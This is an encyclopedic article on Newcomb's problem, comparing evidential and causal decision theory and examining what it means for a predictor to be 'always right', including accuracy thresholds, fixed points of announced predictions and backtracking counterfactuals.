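# Perfect predictors and fixed-point reasoning in decision theory

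## Newcomb's problem and what "always right" can mean

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among available acts, given what it believes and wants. Many of its puzzles involve a predictor, a being or machine that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. Writers often suppose that the predictor is always right. Philosophers disagree about what "always right" means, whether any predictor could be, and whether it changes what the agent should do. The case they debate most is Newcomb's problem.

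### The two boxes

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and knows that the predictor is very accurate, but does not know the forecast.

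| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People who one-box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, and people who two-box nearly always leave with $1,000, which seems to be a good reason to one-box. But there also seems to be a good reason to take both boxes, since the money is already either in the opaque box or not, and two-boxing (the lower row of the table) yields $1,000 more in each column.

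The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. Gregory Benford, who worked with Newcomb, and David Wolpert report in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) that Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. The philosopher Robert Nozick brought the problem into print in 1969. He required only that the predictor be almost certainly right, and he excluded any influence running backwards in time. Newcomb did not insist on perfect prediction either, so later writers added the perfect predictor.

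In online discussions the predictor is usually called Omega. The name goes back at least to January 2008, when the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* cast "a superintelligence from another galaxy" as the predictor. Yudkowsky's Omega had been right on each of 100 observed occasions, which doesn't guarantee that it is always right. By 2010 an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, Adam Bell's *Newcomb's Problem*, described Omega as unquestionably honest and all-knowing, with perfect powers of prediction. The LessWrong wiki describes Omega as sometimes a perfect predictor and sometimes an almost perfect one, and warns that perfection can leave some counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened otherwise) undefined.

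### Two theories of the choice

The two lines of reasoning correspond to two general theories. Both theories rank acts by expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, but they differ in which probabilities they use.

In evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that gives the best expected outcome conditional on the agent's doing it:

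EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

Here A is an act, the sum runs over the possible states of the world S, P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A, and U measures how good the result is.

In causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. David Lewis's version of 1981 sums over hypotheses K, each a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now:

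EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

The probability is no longer conditional on the act. An older version, which Robert Stalnaker proposed in a letter to Lewis in 1972, uses the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do A, then S would obtain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out these and other formulas, which give the same recommendation in Newcomb's problem.

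Under EDT, one-boxing has the higher expected utility because it is strong evidence that the opaque box is full, while two-boxing is strong evidence that the box is empty. Under CDT, two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher because the choice cannot affect what is in the box, so the probability of finding $1,000,000 is the same for both acts.

The CDT calculation does not use the predictor's accuracy. If q is the agent's probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth 1,000 more whatever q is. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the EDT values for a predictor that is 95 per cent accurate, which are 950,000 for one-boxing and 51,000 for two-boxing. These values change with the predictor's accuracy. The two theories rarely conflict in everyday cases. For example, studying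 for an exam is evidence that a student will pass because it helps the student pass.

Schwarz illustrates the case for taking both boxes with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would pay more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent knows what good advice would be without receiving any. One-boxers answer that people who reason this way keep ending up with $1,000. Defenders of CDT reply that one-boxers get more because they had a better pair of options, not because they chose better. The dispute is unresolved. Among specialists in decision theory who answered a survey that Bell cites, 61 per cent would take both boxes and 26 per cent would take one.

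### Three claims about accuracy

A writer who calls the predictor "always right" may be making any of three claims, and they have different consequences.

The weakest claim is that the predictor is reliable, meaning that it is right with some known high probability R, given either choice the agent makes. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, writes the condition as follows:

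P(predicts one-boxing | agent one-boxes) = P(predicts two-boxing | agent two-boxes) = R

The phrase "given either choice" rules out predictors that are accurate only on average. If 99 people in every 100 one-box, a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody will be right 99 per cent of the time but wrong about every two-boxer, so anyone who takes both boxes collects $1,001,000. Neal also requires that nothing else the agent knows should change the probability. An agent who remembers hating a decision theory course, or who notices an early inclination towards one box, should still think the predictor is right with probability R whichever choice they make.

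An agent can't establish much more than a predictor's reliability from observation alone. A predictor with R = 0.99 has a better than one in three chance of getting 100 cases in a row right, so Yudkowsky's Omega could easily be one that sometimes errs. Any stronger claim has to rest on knowledge of how the predictor works or on a stipulation in the problem.

Wolpert and Benford doubt that even the weak claim is consistent with the rest of the story. They distinguish how the prediction depends on the choice, which reflects the predictor's skill, from how the choice depends on the prediction, which a free agent is supposed to control. A free agent could resolve to two-box with probability 3/4 whatever the prediction was. This choice would be statistically independent of the prediction and so could not match it every time, which rules out a perfect predictor. Wolpert and Benford conclude that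 one-boxers and two-boxers are playing two different games, and that the conflict arises at almost any level of accuracy. Neal objects that the two-boxer's game, as they describe it, discards the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. Neal's argument is stronger, because the case for two-boxing requires only that the choice does not cause the prediction, and two things can be correlated without either causing the other. An agent who randomises is still a difficulty for perfect accuracy. Nozick addressed it by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will randomise.

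A stronger claim is that the agent is certain the actual prediction is right, so R = 1. The table cells with payoffs of $0 and $1,001,000 then have probability zero. This claim covers only the agent's actual choice and the actual prediction. It leaves open what would have happened had the agent chosen otherwise.

In its strongest sense, "always right" means that the predictor is right about the choice the agent makes and would also have been right had the agent made the other choice.

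One example distinguishes all three. On Monday the predictor forecasts that Ann will one-box and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. On Tuesday she takes that box and gets the money. If she knew only that the predictor was reliable, with R = 0.99, she had to allow a 1 per cent chance that the box was empty. If she knew it was certainly correct, she could rule that out. What she would have received by taking both boxes depends on whether the forecast would have been different. If it would have stayed the same, the prediction would have been wrong and she would have received $1,001,000, so one-boxing cost her $1,000. If the predictor is correct in every case, it would have forecast two-boxing and she would have received $1,000, so one-boxing gained her $999,000. In both versions she actually wins the same amount and is equally certain beforehand that the forecast is right.

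The usual causal reply to perfect prediction depends on that difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent who one-boxes against a certainly accurate predictor is sure to get $1,000,000 but would have done better by taking both boxes. Ann would have done better if the forecast had stayed the same when she changed her choice, but not if the predictor is correct in every case.

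Authors use the word "infallible" for both of the stronger claims. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2015) uses it for a predictor that is "certainly actually correct". In *Critical Notice*, a review of a book by Jordan Howard Sobel, Fischer (2001) reserves it for a predictor that is necessarily correct, and calls one that is never actually wrong "merely inerrant". Ahmed's infallible predictor is much closer to Fischer's inerrant one than to Fischer's infallible one. Nozick's work doesn't settle the usage. Fischer had once found a hint of the distinction there, but then accepted Sobel's correction that Nozick never explicitly addressed how the two kinds of predictor are related.

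### Predictions that the agent can see

So far the agent has acted without knowing the prediction. In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent. An agent who sees $1,000,000 in the second box knows that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, and an agent who sees it empty knows that the predictor foresaw two-boxing. This is an announced prediction, one that the agent learns before acting and can respond to.

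Let p be the announced prediction and f(p) what the agent does on learning it. The prediction is right exactly when f(p) = p. Such a p is called a fixed point of f, meaning an input that the function returns unchanged. With two predictions and two acts, there are only four possible response functions f.

| The agent's rule | Act on seeing $1,000,000 | Act on seeing an empty box | Predictions that come true |
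|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | One-box | One-box | "One-box" |
| Always two-box | Two-box | Two-box | "Two-box" |
| Do what the predictor foresaw | One-box | Two-box | Both |
| Do the opposite | Two-box | One-box | Neither |

The difficulties begin with the last two rows. If an agent does whatever the predictor foresaw, either prediction would be right, so the predictor's accuracy does not determine which one it will make. An agent who does the opposite has no fixed point. A predictor that must show its forecast to such an agent will be wrong however intelligent or well informed it is, because neither available forecast would be true. Mathematicians can prove that some kinds of function must have a fixed point, but the function from forecasts to this agent's actions is not one of them.

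In the second row, both boxes are transparent. Schwarz reports that many students who one-box in the ordinary problem agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supports one-boxing here. EDT favours two-boxing, since the choice is no longer evidence about contents that the agent can already see. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes both boxes whatever is in them, so a predictor that is always right will predict this and leave the second box empty. The agent never sees the $1,000,000, although EDT still recommends two-boxing in that case.

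None of this arises while the prediction stays hidden. Neal's participants believe that they know everything about the set-up except the prediction, and an agent in that position cannot make its choice depend on whether the forecast was "one-box" or "two-box". If the agent settles on act a, then f(p) = a for every prediction p. This constant function has exactly one fixed point, p = a, so there is always one correct forecast, and the predictor only has to find it. Even an agent that wants to do the opposite of what was predicted cannot act on that wish unless it can work out the forecast for itself.

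Some philosophers hold that perfect accuracy is a harmless simplification, so whatever is rational against a highly reliable predictor is also rational against a perfect one. Others think that a predictor certain to be right changes the problem, because the agent can disregard every outcome in which the prediction fails. Sceptics argue that no predictor inside the world can always be right, since the world may contain something that defies its predictions. Several writers reply that a predictor can announce a prediction and still be right if it chooses a fixed point. A related view in game theory is that players can all foresee how a game will end if foreseeing it gives none of them a reason to act differently. Neal and others argue that near-perfect prediction requires simulating the agent, who then cannot tell whether they are choosing in front of the boxes or inside the simulation.

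## The view that perfect accuracy is a harmless simplification

Many writers on Newcomb's problem treat the perfect predictor as a simplification, like the frictionless surface in a physics problem. No real surface is frictionless, but ignoring friction makes the other forces easier to study, and the answers are nearly right for a very smooth surface. Similarly, assuming that the predictor never errs removes side questions about how often it errs and whether a clever agent could fool it. The agent then only has to decide whether to go by what a choice causes or by what it indicates. In *Is Omega Impossible?*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant calls the powers of Omega, the predictor, a "spherical cow assumption", after the joke about physicists who simplify too much.

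The simplification is harmless only if the right choice against a perfect predictor is also the right choice against a very good one.

### Where the two theories begin to disagree

Suppose the predictor is right with probability R given either choice. A one-boxer then finds the $1,000,000 with probability R. A two-boxer gets $1,000 for certain and finds the $1,000,000 only if the predictor erred, which has probability 1 − R. Under EDT, one-boxing is better when

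1,000,000R > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R)

2,000,000R > 1,001,000

R > 0.5005

A predictor barely better than a coin toss is therefore enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices. The threshold depends on the prizes. Neal calculates that R would have to exceed 0.55 if the opaque box could hold only ten times as much as the transparent one.

| R | One-boxing (EDT) | Two-boxing (EDT) | Lead of one-boxing under EDT | Lead of two-boxing under CDT |
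|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 | $1,000 |

The last column is constant because the CDT calculation does not use R. CDT and EDT already conflict at R = 0.6, and they conflict in the same way at R = 1, where EDT favors one-boxing by a larger margin.

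thiagovscoelho (2025), in *against newcomb*, a blog post, quotes the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez for the same threshold and reports general agreement that accuracy above it makes no difference. That overstates the agreement. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at R = 0.6. Neal thinks many people would take one box even at 0.6, and notes that philosophers often discuss the problem with a predictor that is right only 90 per cent of the time. Both are guessing about what people would do. On what people should do, Neal has the better case. The argument that one-boxers end up richer still holds at R = 0.51, where they average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000. Anyone moved by that argument at 0.99 needs some further reason to drop it at 0.51.

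### From near certainty to certainty

A participant in *Is Omega Impossible?* argues that the best choice is the same at every accuracy above the threshold, so it must also be the same at 100 per cent. That doesn't follow, because something can be true of every number in a series and false of the series' limit. For example, every number in the series 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on is less than 1, but the limit is 1.

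The argument works better if it starts from how each theory values the acts. Under EDT, raising the predictor's accuracy R by 0.01 adds $20,000 to one-boxing's lead, whether R goes from 0.89 to 0.90 or from 0.99 to 1. Under CDT, two-boxing's lead is the same at every value of R. Neither lead jumps when R reaches 1, so someone who would take both boxes against a predictor that is right 99.99 per cent of the time, but one box against a perfect predictor, needs a reason from outside both theories.

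Such a person also has trouble with mixed cases. Imagine a machine that consults a certainly correct predictor 99 times in 100, and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the opaque box. Its forecasts are right 99.5 per cent of the time. Suppose an agent thinks one-boxing is $999,000 better when the predictor is certainly correct, and two-boxing $1,000 better when a coin has decided. If the agent does not know which method the machine used, the natural course is to weight the two amounts by their probabilities:

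0.99 × 999,000 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 989,000

One-boxing comes out far ahead, although the agent is no longer certain that the forecast is right. The same calculation works at lower accuracies. A machine with R = 0.6 could consult the perfect predictor only one time in five and toss a coin otherwise, and one-boxing would still lead by $199,000, as in the table. This is a problem for anyone who changes their answer at certainty, but not for a defender of CDT, who always takes both boxes because two-boxing is $1,000 better in both cases. Those who change their answer could reply that they one-box because certainty lets the agent rule out some outcomes altogether, not because of an amount to be weighed.

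Terence Horgan's argument for one-boxing has the same form whether the predictor is perfect or only extremely reliable. In thiagovscoelho's account, an agent facing a perfect predictor knows "I will act in the manner predicted", and an agent facing an extremely reliable one knows that this is extremely probable. Both must know this without relying on evidence about which act they will choose. thiagovscoelho objects that nobody could. The agent would have to know both the act and the prediction, or know of a mechanism linking them, and such a mechanism would either leave nothing to deliberate about or fail to guarantee a match. The objection seems too strong, since people can know that a photocopy matches the original without seeing either page. Even if it succeeded, it would apply to a 99 per cent predictor as well as a perfect one.

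The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that it is irrational to care whether the predictor is certainly correct. He grants that caring is intuitively attractive, but attributes the intuition to a well-documented cognitive illusion. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), he calls the policy of switching one's answer when the predictor is certain to be correct the "Discontinuous Strategy". Nozick seems to have followed it. According to Wikipedia's article on Newcomb's problem, he defended one-boxing when the predictor is infallible and two-boxing when it is not.

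Ahmed's book discusses this strategy together with the certainty effect, which psychologists have found in choices between gambles. According to Changing Minds' *Certainty Effect*, a fall in probability from 100 to 90 per cent affects people more than a fall from 50 to 40 per cent. Coglode's *We crave clarity over chance and make costly sacrifices to get it* summarises an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which 77 people chose between a sure $30 and an 80 per cent chance of $45. The gamble was worth $36 on average, but 78 per cent of people chose the sure $30.

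Ordinary caution could explain that choice, but not if the same people prefer the $45 gamble when both chances are a quarter as large, which makes them 25 per cent for $30 and 20 per cent for $45. The ratio between the chances hasn't changed, so someone who ranks gambles by expected utility would rank these two in the same order as the original pair.

In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer has a 1 per cent chance of getting nothing at R = 0.99 and is guaranteed $1,000,000 at R = 1. Raising R from 0.99 to 1 adds $10,000 to the expected value of one-boxing, exactly as much as raising it from 0.89 to 0.90, but the certainty effect would make the gain feel much larger. That could explain why someone who takes both boxes against a very good predictor would switch for a perfect one. This explanation is good evidence against a bare intuition that certainty matters. But explaining why a belief is tempting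 does not show that it is false, so an argument for the belief needs a separate answer.

### Accuracy overall and accuracy given each choice

The threshold assumes that the predictor is equally good at recognising one-boxers and two-boxers. In 1975 the philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out that "highly accurate" need not mean this. According to Neal, Levi took the phrase to describe the predictor's overall success rate and argued that the problem then has no determinate solution.

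Suppose 10,000 people play, of whom 9,900 take both boxes and 100 take one. One predictor guesses "both" every time. Another correctly predicts the choices of 99 per cent of each group.

| | Always predicts two-boxing | Right about 99 per cent of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts about the 100 one-boxers | 0 | 99 |
| Correct forecasts about the 9,900 two-boxers | 9,900 | 9,801 |
| Overall accuracy | 99 per cent | 99 per cent |
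| Average winnings of one-boxers | $0 | $990,000 |
| Average winnings of two-boxers | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The two predictors have the same overall accuracy, but EDT recommends taking both boxes against the one that always predicts "both" and taking one box against the other. An agent who knows only that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time can't tell which recommendation applies.

MathWorld's *Newcomb's Paradox* avoids the difficulty by using separate probabilities that the opaque box is full, p₁ if the agent takes one box and p₂ if the agent takes both. EDT then favours one-boxing when 1,000,000p₁ is greater than 1,000,000p₂ + 1,000, that is, when p₁ exceeds p₂ by more than 0.001. If the predictor always says "both", p₁ and p₂ are both zero, so its 99 per cent success rate gives the agent no reason to forgo the $1,000.

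Neal removes the ambiguity by requiring the predictor to be accurate given either choice. This is fair, since whoever poses a problem may say what the agent knows, but it means that a single figure for the predictor's record is not enough. Yudkowsky's version of the problem, in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, gives separate results for one-boxers and two-boxers.

Levi's objection also becomes weaker as accuracy rises. A predictor that made only one mistake in the 10,000 games would be right about at least 99 of the 100 one-boxers, and one that made no mistakes would be right about all of them. In this respect, perfect accuracy does remove a complication. But if nobody took one box, a predictor that always said "both" would have a perfect record that contained no evidence about one-boxers. Neal excludes such cases by requiring that some participants take one box and others take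 both.

### What the agent knows about itself

A predictor that is equally accurate about both groups may still be less accurate about a particular agent. Neal tries to address this by requiring that nothing else the agent knows should change the odds, but this condition is easy to violate.

Neal illustrates the point with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019). On a game show, an oracle named Cassandra, who is right 99 per cent of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that Cassandra has left the opaque box empty. She takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Viger and colleagues use the story against two-boxers, but Neal points out that EDT also recommends two-boxing here, since her choice gives her no further evidence about the box.

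Neal then supposes that the student has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and has not heard what other philosophy students think. If she considers herself typical of them, her choice is evidence of what they do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. If she thinks her background makes her unusual, she has no reason to trust the 99 per cent figure in her case.

The method of prediction can cause the same trouble. One participant in *Is Omega Impossible?* imagines a predictor that asks people what they will do and believes them. Since some people are honest, the predictor might well do better than chance, but the best plan would be to promise to take one box and then take both. An agent who remembers making that promise already knows that the opaque box is full.

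High accuracy makes it harder for agents to think of themselves as exceptions. If a predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, Neal notes, someone with an unusual trait might reasonably suspect that they belong to the other 10 per cent. At 99.99 per cent, they would have to believe that they were the one person in 10,000 it gets wrong, and at R = 1 they could not be an exception at all.

But perfect accuracy also limits how agents can choose, while leaving out friction in a physics problem puts no comparable limit on how anyone pushes a block. In another of Neal's examples, participants choose using some random process, and half take one box with probability 0.8 while the other half do so with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell these groups apart, but can't foresee the random results, achieves R = 0.8. An agent who has settled on a 0.8 probability of taking one box can infer that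 the $1,000,000 is in the box, and would collect $1,001,000 by taking both. If R = 1, either nobody chooses this way or the predictor can foresee the random results too.

Neal does not analyse the perfect predictor because he does not see how one could exist, or how a participant could be certain of facing one. Being less than certain makes little difference to the choice. An agent who is 98 per cent sure that the predictor is perfect, and otherwise thinks it no better than a coin toss, should use an accuracy of R = 0.99. One-boxing is then worth $979,000 more under EDT, and two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more under CDT.

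The doubt about existence is more serious. The limit argument raises R while keeping everything else the same, but a real predictor might have to work differently to become nearly perfect. Neal thinks it would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and that CDT would then recommend one-boxing. If so, very accurate and moderately accurate predictors work differently, and the table leaves out this difference even though it changes what CDT recommends.

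### The suspicion of trickery

The sceptic who began *Is Omega Impossible?* thinks a being that is right 100 times out of 100 is more likely to be a con man than a real predictor, and would take only the opaque box because a con man could slip the money in or out after the choice. Magicians already do similar tricks reliably. They make signed cards appear in sealed envelopes, and the illusionists Siegfried and Roy made tigers appear in empty cages night after night.

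This is sound as a point about evidence. A perfect predictor and a competent conjuror would both produce an unbroken record, so the record isn't evidence for one over the other. Someone who thought beforehand that a conjuror was a million times more likely should still think so after 100 successes.

The suspicion also affects what CDT recommends. Let t be the agent's probability that the contents of the box will depend on the actual choice through some trick. If there is a trick, one-boxing causes the agent to end up $999,000 richer than two-boxing would. If there isn't, one-boxing costs $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is

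999,000t − 1,000(1 − t) = 1,000,000t − 1,000

which is positive once t is greater than 0.001. A follower of CDT who sees more than one chance in a thousand of such a trick should take one box, just as a follower of EDT would. With these prizes, even a slight suspicion is enough to end the conflict between the theories.

The usual reply is that the problem rules out the trick. The agent is sure that the contents will not change, and an agent who suspects otherwise faces a different problem. It does not matter whether a real Omega could ever earn that trust. Schwarz remarks in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that suitable predictors are hard to find but unnecessary, because people face Newcomb's problem as long as they believe that someone has predicted their choice.

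The sceptic would also distrust a predictor that was right 75 per cent of the time, suspecting a con man pretending to have limits. But a modest record is easier to explain without trickery. One participant in the discussion, who claims no special powers, reports doing slightly better than chance at predicting how people choose in problems of this kind. For a reader who can't put the thought of trickery aside, a predictor that is right 60 per cent of the time is probably a better example than Omega, because it is accurate enough for the theories to disagree about what to choose and can be explained without special powers.

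The sceptic accepted that the problem needs no mysterious powers, then asked why anyone would include Omega. Other participants answered that a perfect predictor stops people from discussing how they would outwit it instead of the problem itself, and that such problems are idealised tests for theories of choice rather than preparation for meeting an Omega. The participant who compared the assumption to a spherical cow added, however, that perfect accuracy does become important when the agents are computer programs that simulate one another.

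## The view that a predictor certain to be right changes the problem

R = 1 is not a special case in the expected-value calculations. But an agent who is certain that the forecast is right can rule out the two outcomes in which the predictor errs, which an agent facing a 99.99 per cent predictor can't do.

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | ~~$0~~ |
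| Take both boxes | ~~$1,001,000~~ | $1,000 |

If the predictor is certain to be right, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000. Schmidtz and Wright report in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) that Nozick switched to one-boxing in this case. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed sees no reason to switch. Other papers on this case include Hubin and Ross's *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (1985) and Sobel's *Infallible predictors* (1988).

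### Outcomes that cannot occur

The usual case for two-boxing is called a dominance argument because two-boxing does better whichever prediction was made. But if the predictor is certain to be right, the agent can rule out one of the two outcomes under each prediction. One-boxers ask why it should matter that $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 if getting $1,001,000 is impossible.

A different choice of columns seems to support them. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, credits this version to John Ferejohn.

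| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Here neither act dominates. If the predictor is certain to be right, only the left-hand column remains, and one-boxing wins.

Schmidtz and Wright explain that a table can support a dominance argument only if the agent's act does not affect which column is actual. The act does not affect what the predictor forecast, because the forecast was made earlier. It is less clear that the act does not affect whether the forecast is right. If the predictor foresaw one-boxing, then with that forecast held fixed, the agent makes it right by taking one box and would make it wrong by taking both. Craig defends Ferejohn's table with Steven Brams's argument that it fits a predictor with no control over when it is right. For CDT, however, what matters is whether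 the agent has any control over that.

Two-boxers also reply that an outcome can be certain not to happen and still be what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. A pedestrian who decides not to step in front of a bus is certain not to be hit, but decides this because stepping out would have led to a collision. One-boxers can answer that the pedestrian can rule out the collision only after deciding to stay on the pavement, whereas the agent in front of the boxes can rule out getting $1,001,000 before deciding anything.

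Horgan, whom thiagovscoelho quotes, puts the disagreement in terms of what an agent has the power to do. For the one-boxer, the agent already knows that the forecast will match the act and can't falsify it, but can take one box and get $1,000,000 or take both and get $1,000. For the two-boxer, the opaque box is already full or empty, and the agent can't change which. If it is full, the agent can get $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,001,000 by taking both. If it is empty, the agent can get $0 or $1,000, so taking both boxes is better either way.

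### Two readings of "if I were to take both boxes"

A claim about what an agent has the power to get is a claim about what the agent would get by choosing differently, and such claims are ambiguous. Gallow (2021) gives an example in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*. You are standing on top of a high building with no safety net below. I say that if you were to jump, you would die. You reply that you have no death wish, so if you were to jump, there would be a net and you would live. Neither statement seems false. I imagined you jumping from the building as it is, while you assumed that you would jump only if it were safe and so imagined a net.

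Philosophers call your reading "backtracking" because you reason from a different act back to a different past. In the opening section, Ann took one box and found $1,000,000. The question of what would have happened if she had taken both can be read in the same two ways.

| | The past stays fixed | The predictor stays right |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's forecast | One-boxing, as before | Two-boxing |
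| Contents of the opaque box | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| Ann's winnings from both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

David Lewis took the fixed past to be the standard reading and saw no reason to depart from it in Newcomb's problem. Allan Gibbard and William Harper applied it even to a predictor they called infallible, meaning that it in fact always predicts correctly. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out an odd consequence of their reading. An undecided agent might think both "if I were to one-box I would get a million" and "if I were to two-box I would get just a thousand", but Gibbard and Harper have to count the conditional about whichever act the agent is not going to perform as false. They can stipulate that the conditionals in their theory do not backtrack, though conditionals in ordinary English often do. For example, someone known to insist on eight hours' sleep can truthfully say "If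 I had got up at six, I would have gone to bed at ten."

If "always right" means that the agent is certain the actual forecast is correct, both readings remain open. Schmidtz and Wright describe a predictor that is always right, but for an uninteresting reason. It has no million dollars, never puts anything in the opaque box, and has someone explain this to every participant. Everyone then takes both boxes, as predicted. If someone had taken one box, the predictor would have been wrong.

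Schmidtz and Wright use the story against Nozick's switch, since two-boxing is plainly right in the story even though the predictor never errs. The story doesn't refute a one-boxer who requires the predictor to be accurate given either choice.

If the predictor is correct in every case, only the backtracking reading is available. Craig, whose predictor is God, borrows a short proof from Alvin Plantinga:

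1. If the agent were to take both boxes, God would have believed that the agent would take both.
2. If the agent were to take both boxes and God had believed this, the opaque box would be empty.
3. So if the agent were to take both boxes, the opaque box would be empty.

The proof is valid, and a parallel one shows that the box would be full if the agent took only that box. Craig adds that if God cannot err, there is no possible world in which God predicts one-boxing and the agent two-boxes. Lewis's instruction to keep the past as it was cannot be followed fully, because some of the past has to change with the choice.

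This strongest sense of "always right" therefore does change the problem. It also creates a difficulty for CDT, which relies on what would happen if the choice changed but the forecast stayed the same, a combination the set-up makes impossible. But the stipulation assumes nearly the whole case for one-boxing. Lewis, Gibbard and Harper deny line 1 of the proof for ordinary predictors, and a perfect record gives them no reason to accept it.

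### Horgan's argument for keeping the predictor right

Horgan tried to show that one-boxers can use the backtracking reading without such a stipulation. According to Craig, Horgan accepted that ordinary conditionals hold the past fixed but argued that a conditional's purpose, in this case making a decision, can justify another reading. The agent is practically certain that the predictor does not err in the actual world, and this certainty doesn't depend on any view about which act the agent will choose. On this argument, worlds in which the predictor errs are therefore irrelevant to the decision, and the closest relevant world in which the agent takes both boxes is one where the opaque box is empty.

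Ellery Eells objected that this is circular. To be certain "independently" of the choice that the predictor is right, the agent must already believe that it would be right whatever the agent chose, which is the backtracking claim itself. Horgan replied that the independence concerns evidence. The agent's grounds for trusting the predictor include no premise about which act the agent will perform, and one can check this without considering what would have happened otherwise. This answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't show that an agent who knows a mistake will not happen is entitled to ignore that possibility when asking what would have happened.

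To support two-boxers, Eells also proposed a rule that an imagined world may differ from the actual one only in ways that the different act causes. Horgan answered that this rule just restates the two-boxer's position. He nevertheless came to call the debate a "hopeless stalemate", because a two-boxer can, without contradiction, refuse to give any reason for holding the past fixed other than the conditionals that result from doing so.

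Craig thinks Horgan gave up too early. He argues that if the dispute is about how to read conditionals, neither side should settle it by citing conditionals, and that Horgan's own argument avoids doing so. In support, he uses a case of Horgan's in which taking both boxes leads to the agent's death, which makes the two-boxer's principle disastrous for anyone who holds it. But this is the familiar complaint that two-boxers end up worse off, and Lewis's answer, that the predictor rewards only the irrational, applies here too.

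Horgan returned to the problem in a new essay for the collection *Essays on Paradoxes*. His argument there no longer uses conditionals and relies only on the agent's knowledge that the forecast will match the act, but it still doesn't establish that one-boxing is correct. In thiagovscoelho's account, Horgan concludes that agents may disregard the outcomes in which the predictor errs but cannot show that they must, and calls the problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason", a conflict between principles that are each part of rationality.

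### Whether the reading settles the choice

Most of this debate rests on the assumption that the truth of the backtracking conditionals settles whether to take one box or both. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, defends that assumption against John Martin Fischer, who claimed that a two-boxer can accept these conditionals and still use the dominance argument. Carlson finds Fischer's argument ingenious but unsuccessful.

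*Two-boxing is irrational* grants Gibbard and Harper their reading of the conditionals and defends one-boxing anyway. The argument starts from a businessman whose only aim is to make more than his rival would have made in his place. He thinks the rival would have made $1 million, so he has an ordinary aim, to make more than $1 million, and therefore a reason to reject an easy deal worth $900,000. A two-boxer's aim is to get more than one-boxing would have yielded. Having decided to take both boxes, the two-boxer believes the opaque box is empty, so the corresponding ordinary aim is to get more than $0. But one-boxing would serve that aim too, since all the evidence still links one-boxing with $1,000,000. The two-boxer is left with an aim that can only be stated as a comparison with what would have happened, and according to the paper, no such aim can justify an act by itself.

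A two-boxer will reject that last principle, because on the causal view a justification only needs to compare what would happen under each option. The perfect case also exposes a weak step in the argument. Once the agent is certain of two-boxing, the probability of finding $1,000,000 given one-boxing is no longer defined, as the paper acknowledges. The paper argues correctly that this gives the agent no reason to deny the link between one-boxing and the money, but an undefined probability doesn't support the link either.

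Some two-boxers have also given up the dominance argument. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to that argument's main principle and propose a different argument for two-boxing, based on how rational choice relates to guidance and to getting the most actual value. Crossing out cells in a payoff table does not by itself answer this new argument.

Fischer's *Critical Notice of Jordan Howard Sobel Puzzles for the Will* shows that certainty about the predictor doesn't always have the same effect. Sobel considers agents who are sure, or nearly sure, that someone has foreseen whatever they will do. He finds no rational choice in a case named after Samarra, the city where Death waits for a man who has fled there to escape, because the agent would give up any decision after reflecting on having made it. He thinks there is a rational choice in Newcomb's problem.

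### Determinism and backward causation

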